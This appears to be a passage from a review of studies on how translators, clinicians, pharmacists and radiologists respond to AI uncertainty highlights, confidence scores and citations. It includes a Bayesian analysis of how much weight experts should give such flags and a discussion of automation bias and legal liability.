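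Most translators said that the highlights had not improved their work or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Translators rated the consensus highlights little better, although other professionals had in effect made these by hand. They may have underrated the highlights, since they corrected more planted errors with them than without. But professionals will probably switch off flags that annoy them, and the researchers' editing software had a button for doing so.

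### Good highlights or an urge to edit?

When a translator edits a highlighted word, the word may have been wrong, or the highlight may have prompted a needless change. Sarti and colleagues separated these explanations by laying each set of highlights over the edits of translators who had never seen any. If those translators also changed the marked words more often than the rest, the marks must have been in sensible places. The measure is a ratio:

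Λ = P(edit | marked) / P(edit | unmarked)

A value of 1 means that translators edited marked and unmarked text equally often. For randomly placed marks, the ratio was 1.2 in Italian and 1.1 in Dutch. The results for the uncertainty highlights were:

| Translators | Marked text edited | Unmarked text edited | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, saw the highlights | 25% | 11% | 2.3 |
| Italian, saw none | 11% | 4% | 2.8 |
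| Dutch, saw the highlights | 20% | 8% | 2.5 |
| Dutch, saw none | 22% | 12% | 1.8 |

The highlights were evidently better than random, because translators who couldn't see them still edited the highlighted text about two to three times as often as the rest. Seeing them had different effects in the two languages. The Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much of the highlighted text as those who didn't, and nearly three times as much of the rest. Either the highlights made them suspicious of everything, or these three people edit more than the three they were compared with.

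The Dutch translators changed about the same share of the marked text whether or not they saw the marks, but those who saw them changed less of the unmarked text. If marks draw attention away from unmarked text, they could make readers worse at catching errors the signal misses. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the difference between the languages, but with groups this small, individual differences are at least as likely an explanation.

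A hospital could also use this method by computing flags for AI-written notes without showing them, then checking whether clinicians edit the flagged sentences more often than unflagged ones. If they don't, the flags are probably not worth showing.

### Flags on summaries and pill bottles

Experts and confidence signals both missed omissions in the evidence discussed earlier, the signals because they can only score words that are there. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by flagging sentences in the patient's record as well as in the summary. A second model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence of the record five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it. The software puts a blue flag on record sentences that seem important and missing from the summary, and a red flag on summary sentences that the record doesn't seem to support. The researchers set the thresholds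 using documents with known errors so that, on average, the software should leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged.

In 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, and took no longer. Bedi and colleagues also report a figure of 79.0%, which includes omissions that were flagged but that the clinician did not detect. Like the translators, the clinicians made only partial use of the flags. The gain of ten percentage points is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the pilot had only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper.

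The number of flags could be a problem in practice. For summaries of hospital stays, the software put blue flags on 62% of the sentences in the record, or about 71 per patient. For one hospital system's discharge summaries, it flagged 236 sentences per patient. This is partly because the researchers define omissions broadly. In the hospital-stay records, nearly half of all sentences counted as omissions, although a summary about a seventh as long as the record has to leave most of it out. A clinician who checks every blue flag would read most of the record. Red flags were much rarer, covering 8% to 24% of summary sentences, and they caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

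A more rigorous trial tested pharmacists, although its model recognised pills in photographs and wrote no text. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 licensed US pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with a reference image and accept or reject each one. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles unaided and 100 with the model's advice. Half were told only whether the pills matched in features such as colour and shape. The others also saw a chart of 50 predictions by the model, with a narrow green peak if it was confident and a flat spread if it was not. The model is normally right more than 98% of the time, but the researchers chose the bottles so that its advice was right for only 79% of them.

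| Bottle and advice | Right without help | Right with advice only | Right with advice and uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pills, model rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, model accepts | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, model accepts | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, model rejects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from following advice to accept the wrong pills. The evidence for this is very weak, because each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice. The 15 pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart rejected the wrong pills in 25 of 30 decisions, and the 15 who did not see it did so in 23 of 30.

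Pharmacists who saw the chart of the model's uncertainty also rejected more of the bottles that the model had rightly accepted, 5.9% compared with 0.8% for those who saw only the advice. When the model advised acceptance, the chart seems to have made pharmacists more suspicious of good and bad bottles alike. It helped more when the model advised rejection, since pharmacists who saw it rejected more of the wrong pills and fewer of the right ones. Over all bottles, the group without the chart did slightly better. Most bottles in an ordinary pharmacy are filled correctly, so needless rejections would matter even more there than in the trial.

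*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports eye-tracking results for the pharmacists in this trial. Those who saw the uncertainty chart spent longer looking at the original images. This may be a good sign, since a flag should make people look again, though Tsai and colleagues warn about the added mental effort. The longer viewing is hard to reconcile with the companion paper, where pharmacists with the chart decided faster in three of the four situations.

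### Accuracy on similar cases

An alternative to a confidence score for a single answer is to tell the reader how often the model has been right on similar cases. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for clinical software in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a study with 272 participants. They also report that stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

The participants were almost certainly not clinicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to have described the same study earlier, with the same number of participants, the same five conditions and several of the same researchers. The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They chose this task partly because it needs no expertise. The adviser was a conventional prediction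 model that was right for 32 of the 40 people in the test.

To get the figure on similar cases, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's successes and failures. The second model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the first model had been right within the relevant group.

| Help shown | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
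| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |

People shown the model's accuracy on similar cases scored 1.9 percentage points higher than people shown its overall accuracy, which is less than one extra right answer in 40. With about 55 people per group, this difference could easily be chance. People shown the ordinary confidence score did at least as well, so the study doesn't support replacing confidence scores with accuracy on similar cases.

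Gurney and colleagues also report that the figure for similar cases was especially valuable when the model was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues' earlier results contradict this, unless the comparison is only with confidence scores. They chose the model's eight errors so that four came with a reassuring figure and four with a figure that suggested the model might be wrong. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing a figure that suggested an error cut the odds that a participant would follow the wrong prediction by about 40%. When the figure was reassuring, the odds were 1.9 times as high with the figure for similar cases and 2.8 times as high with the confidence score, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

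False reassurance is a serious worry with language models because they can make steady errors, which they repeat every time. Semantic entropy would rate such an answer as safe, and a doctor who saw that rating might be less likely to question the answer than one who saw no rating. Showing the model's accuracy on similar cases could help, since a model that always gets a certain kind of dose wrong would have a poor record on such doses. But someone would first have to mark enough of its past answers.

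### What makes a flag useful

The experiment with programmers gave the clearest evidence that it matters what a flag predicts. The two kinds of highlight covered equal amounts of code, but programmers used only the highlights that predicted a needed change. The evidence from the translation study is less clear. Highlights based on other translators' corrections led to only two more corrections of planted errors than highlights based on the model's uncertainty, though they marked only about two-thirds of the planted errors. Perhaps translators take highlights more seriously when fewer of them are false, but the study was too small to test this.

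A flag also has to narrow the search for errors. Most participants in a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues disliked a design that gave the whole program a single score, because they would still have to look for the fault. They also found exact probabilities on every token distracting and preferred shading. These are opinions about mock-ups, not measured gains. One score may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to accept a bottle. Long answers need more specific flags, but flagging individual sentences helps little if the software flags two-thirds of them.

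Readers also need to know what to do about a flag. Even with the right tokens highlighted, one programmer complained of not knowing whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. An older study of physicians shows how much this can matter. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google Translate's Chinese version of their discharge instructions. Thirty saw an automated label rating how well each translation kept the meaning. The other 35 saw the Chinese translated back into English.

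Physicians who saw the labels made better decisions overall, on a measure that gives more weight to confident answers, but those who saw the English back-translation caught more of the clinically dangerous errors. This was partly because the software gave favourable labels to some dangerous translations. Of nine that bilingual physicians considered a moderate or greater risk to patients, it labelled two as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of its meaning. Back-translation is also unreliable, since the second translation can add or hide errors. But it gave physicians English text about drugs and diagnoses, which they were well qualified to judge, while physicians with the labels had to trust a verdict on text in a language they couldn't read.

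Sources can serve the same purpose as flags, although they can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered exam questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its citations and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the answers without citations, so the model's advice alone might have produced much of that gain.

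The risk appeared in cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported the model's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one citation supported it. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the physicians rated them themselves, and those already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources generously. Still, citations are a poor safeguard if readers check only whether they seem to agree with the model.

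For the apixaban example in the previous section, a more useful flag might highlight only the dose, show that the model gave 5 mg in half of its other attempts, and link to the official dosing table. The doctor would then know which detail to check and where to check it. Nobody seems to have tested a display like this with doctors.

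## Do experts give flags the right weight?

Experts usually shift their judgments towards a machine's advice, but seldom by the right amount. Radiologists and Danish family doctors gave too little weight to a machine's predictions, while physicians in another study kept following a wrong classification through 60 patients. These studies tested predictions from medical images, diagnostic tools, citations and patient labels, not flags computed from a language model's uncertainty, so they are only indirect evidence of how experts treat such flags.

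### How far should a flag move an expert?

The right response to a flag follows from Bayes' rule, which works with odds, meaning the chance that an answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the flag's likelihood ratio. A flag that marks 64% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones has a ratio of 3.2. If 10% of answers are wrong, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9 before the flag. Multiplying 1/9 by 3.2 gives odds of 0.36, so a flagged answer is wrong 26% of the time.

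An expert who has read the answer can start from a better estimate of whether it is wrong than the average error rate. The absence of a flag is also evidence, and it multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by (1 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.45.

| Expert's estimate that the answer is wrong | With a flag | Without a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 76% | 31% |

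An expert who put the risk at 2% should therefore move to about 6% and may still be right to override the flag. If missing an error is ten times as harmful as making a needless check, checking is worthwhile when the risk is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The expert at 6% can skip the check, while a colleague who started at 10% should check. Counting how many flags experts ignore is therefore not enough to show whether they underuse them. The programmers who left three-quarters of the highlighted unlikely tokens unchanged, and the translators who said that highlights did not help, may have been right about most of the individual highlights.

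The rule assumes that the expert's opinion and the flag are separate pieces of evidence, so it gives the wrong result when the same features mislead both. Suppose an expert finds 50 of 100 wrong answers suspicious, and the signal flags 44 of those 50 but only 20 of the 50 that look sound. The signal still catches 64 of the 100, but its sensitivity is only 40% for answers that look sound to the expert. If its false-alarm rate for those answers is still 20%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the expert who put the chance of error at 2% should raise it to about 4% after a flag.

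A doctor may also doubt a correct answer for the same reason that the signal flags it. For example, an unusual drug name might make the doctor suspicious and also get a low token probability. Suppose the signal flags 88% of the wrong answers that the doctor already doubts and 60% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 1.5. A doctor who thought an answer was 50% likely to be wrong should then move to 59% instead of 76%, because the flag adds little to the doubt the doctor already had.

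Errors shared by the expert and the model are most dangerous when they produce no flag. If a paediatrician and a model both rely on the outdated advice on peanuts, then under the simple rule the missing flag should lower the paediatrician's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong from 2% to 1%, even though the answer is wrong.

### Dermatologists and supporting citations

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, described in the previous section, lets us compare experts' behaviour with this standard. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries. Three were still in specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after it. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The advice came from an open model, Llama-4 Scout, and the citations were passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the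 model's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

The experts corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

A citation is a cue of reliability but not a confidence signal, because nobody computes it to measure the model's doubt. It was still informative here. Three physicians rated the citations on 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues took the majority verdict. The model was right 92.9% of the time when at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did. Treated as a flag, lack of support marked 13 of 24 wrong answers and 25 of 168 correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.6, which is close to the 3.2 in the example above.

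Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how physicians used the model's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to the model's answer when they were first wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were first right and the model was wrong. Both were about 64% overall, but they depended heavily on the citations.

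| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The column totals show that physicians gave up their own answer three times as often when they perceived support in the citations, while the model's accuracy rose much less. Without perceived support, the model was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements (67%), and the physicians gave up their own answer in 19 (25%). With perceived support, the model was right in 121 of 144 (84%), and they gave up their own answer in 108 (75%).

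The physicians also trusted the model too little overall. They rejected correct advice in 61 cases and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 17. The published counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 608 for the physicians who used it. Accepting every answer would have raised their scores, but they would have caught none of the model's errors. The physicians could not have known the model's accuracy, since their invitations did not mention that some of its answers were wrong.

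Support was not randomly assigned, so the study can't prove that citations caused the physicians to give in, although they were told to rate each passage regardless of whether they thought the model's answer was correct. The comparison of resistance to wrong advice also rests on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% with support and 79% to 100% without) but do not overlap. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which even randomly chosen citations increased trust in a model's answers. This suggests that the presence of a citation alone can persuade people, although the participants were not experts and the experiment measured only self-reported trust.

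A passage can mislead readers when it is about the right disease but does not establish the answer. The physicians had little trouble finding text on the topic, because the software had highlighted the relevant sentences, but they had more trouble deciding whether that text established the answer.

### Radiologists who moved too little, or the wrong way

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how radiologists weigh a machine's predictions. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without a prediction from an image-recognition model. The 2026 version is the latest revision of a paper first posted in July 2023, and the image model dates from 2019.

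The model had an AUROC of 0.85, measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the model's but did not make those estimates more accurate on average.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with Bayes' rule by fitting two weights:

log odds after = 0.88 × log odds before + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio)

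If the radiologist's opinion and the prediction were independent, both weights should be 1. At a weight of 0.26, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 would have the same effect as a fully weighted flag with a ratio of only 1.35.

The model's predictions made radiologists less accurate in some cases, mainly when those predictions were uncertain. Giving a prediction too little weight cannot by itself explain this, because the radiologist's estimate would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The researchers attribute it to radiologists treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

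For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of disease, while the model predicts 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist treats the prediction as more evidence of disease and raises the estimate. But the model's lower prediction is based on the same shadow, so the estimate should probably fall. In the experiment, predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when correct use of the information would have lowered them.

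The predictions also did harm when radiologists were confident that an abnormality was absent. An experiment with 377 US residents suggests one reason. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked them to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's answer. By Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength should change an estimate most when the estimate starts near 50%, but participants changed theirs most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. Telling them how accurate the AI was did not remove the pattern. These participants were not experts, but an expert who gives flags too little weight on average might still give too much to one that contradicts a firm opinion.

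Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the model alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, made a similar argument in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol. He described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

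Radiologists may rely on a tool more as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at one US health system who used software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but 12% by the second. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

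Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the decline could reflect learning or automation bias. Deciding between the two would require knowing how many flags were false. Their paper cites a meta-analysis in which programs of this kind had an average sensitivity of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. If 15% of the scans showed a clot, nearly half of such a program's flags would be false, and a 12% rejection rate would be far too low. But the hospital's software may have been much more accurate, in which case 12% could be about right.

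Machine advice can also improve experts' sense of when they are right. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had AI support. Calibration matters for flags because the likelihood-ratio rule starts from the expert's estimate. If that estimate is badly calibrated, the result will be wrong even if the expert gives the flag the right weight.

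### The same evidence from a machine and a test strip

Experts might distrust a machine's advice because they doubt its accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who estimated the chance that fictitious patients had a urinary tract infection. Half the physicians then saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and the other half saw the result of a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers gave both the same stated accuracy, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%.

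The dipstick changed the physicians' estimates by an average of 18 percentage points, and the AI tool changed them by 11. About a third of the physicians who saw the AI tool's result hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result. It was reasonable to give the tool somewhat less weight because it drew on the patient's medical history, part of which the physicians had already read, but this overlap can hardly justify ignoring the tool.

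A negative result on either test is stronger evidence than a positive one. The physicians took this into account for the dipstick but not for the AI tool. The table shows the estimates a physician who started at 50% would reach using their average weights.

| Result | Bayes' rule | Physicians, dipstick | Physicians, AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

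Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Physicians learn that a negative dipstick helps rule out an infection, but they had no such rule for the new tool, even though the researchers had told them its sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Readers of flags would probably need similar training in how much weight to give a flag or its absence.

The physicians also counted the same evidence twice. In a later part of the study, they saw both the AI result and the dipstick result, and the researchers told some of them that the AI tool had already used the dipstick. These physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the two results were independent. In a comparison of similar cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result nearly doubled antibiotic prescribing. A doctor who sees both a low token probability and a high semantic entropy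 for one answer could make the same mistake, because both measure the same model's uncertainty.

### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

Physicians can also hold on to machine advice when the evidence they see contradicts it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 223 self-reported physicians. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered.

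The patients' classification made no difference to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Vinas and colleagues define the drug's true effectiveness as the difference between the two recovery rates, so the correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

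| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working drug: patients given it | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: patients given it | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the working drug, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, so six or seven fewer patients recovered than if all 30 had been treated. With the useless drug, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and could see that about 18 of them recovered anyway, but still rated the drug moderately effective.

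It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the label at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. Their mistake was not revising that trust as the results came in. This mistake may have little to do with AI, because members of the public also made it in an earlier study that did not describe the classification as AI-based.

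What each group knew beforehand may explain why the Danish physicians ignored a useful tool while the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study believed a useless one. The Danish physicians knew the disease and had given their own estimate before they saw the AI's verdict. The other group saw the label first and had no medical knowledge to set against it. If this explanation is right, experts will tend to discount flags in their own specialty and rely on them too much in unfamiliar areas. A missing flag would then be most persuasive to readers who are unlikely to notice an error themselves.

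### Does seniority help?

In the skin diagnosis experiment described earlier, medical students followed incorrect AI advice noticeably more often than experienced primary care physicians did, Columbia DBMI reports. Xu, one of the researchers, says that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced reader may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

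Among qualified doctors, seniority seems to matter much less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between radiologists' experience and how often they agreed with the software. Age did not predict which Danish physicians used the AI tool. The dermatology physicians improved at every level of experience. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited, and they cite a study by Martin (2026) in which radiologists gained more if they judged their own accuracy realistically. Training in AI does not always prevent mistakes either. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a course on AI and still did worse with flawed advice.

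These studies measured different things. A senior doctor who ignored every flag would resist all the wrong advice but would also miss the correct advice. Junior doctors also have good reason to respond more to flags. If a junior puts the risk of an error at 20% and a senior colleague puts it at 2%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 should raise the junior's estimate to 44% and the senior's to 6%. Both have used the flag correctly if the junior looks the answer up and the senior does not.

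### Bonuses and lawsuits

Paying experts to be accurate may not improve how they use a machine's advice. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, and the effect of the machine's predictions did not differ significantly between them and radiologists who were not offered it. This fits their explanation that radiologists do not realise that two pieces of evidence overlap, since trying harder would not reveal the overlap.

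The threat of a lawsuit can change what a doctor does without changing what the doctor believes. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock trials of radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

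In the earlier example, a missed error was ten times as harmful as a needless check, so an expert who saw a 6% chance of error could override the flag. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed error twenty times as bad for the doctor as a needless check, the threshold for checking falls from 9% to about 5%, and the same doctor will check. The patient gains little from this and may need another scan. Michael Bernstein, who led the jury research, worries about this kind of defensive medicine. The jurors considered flags on scans, but a doctor who ignored a flag on a chatbot's answer might look just as careless in court.

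The other experiments give little sign that such fears drove behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists reported the higher of their own estimate and the model's, as a doctor afraid of missing something might. The radiologists did not do this, and they lowered their estimates when the model confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent. When Huang and colleagues asked the Danish physicians what they had considered in deciding whether to use the AI tool, none mentioned liability. But malpractice suits are almost unheard of in Denmark, and a mistake in either experiment could not have harmed a patient.

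Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. A doctor who had overridden a flag would have good reason to want jurors to know that rate. If the doctor had correctly estimated the risk at 2% before the flag appeared, about 94 of every 100 such flags would be false alarms.
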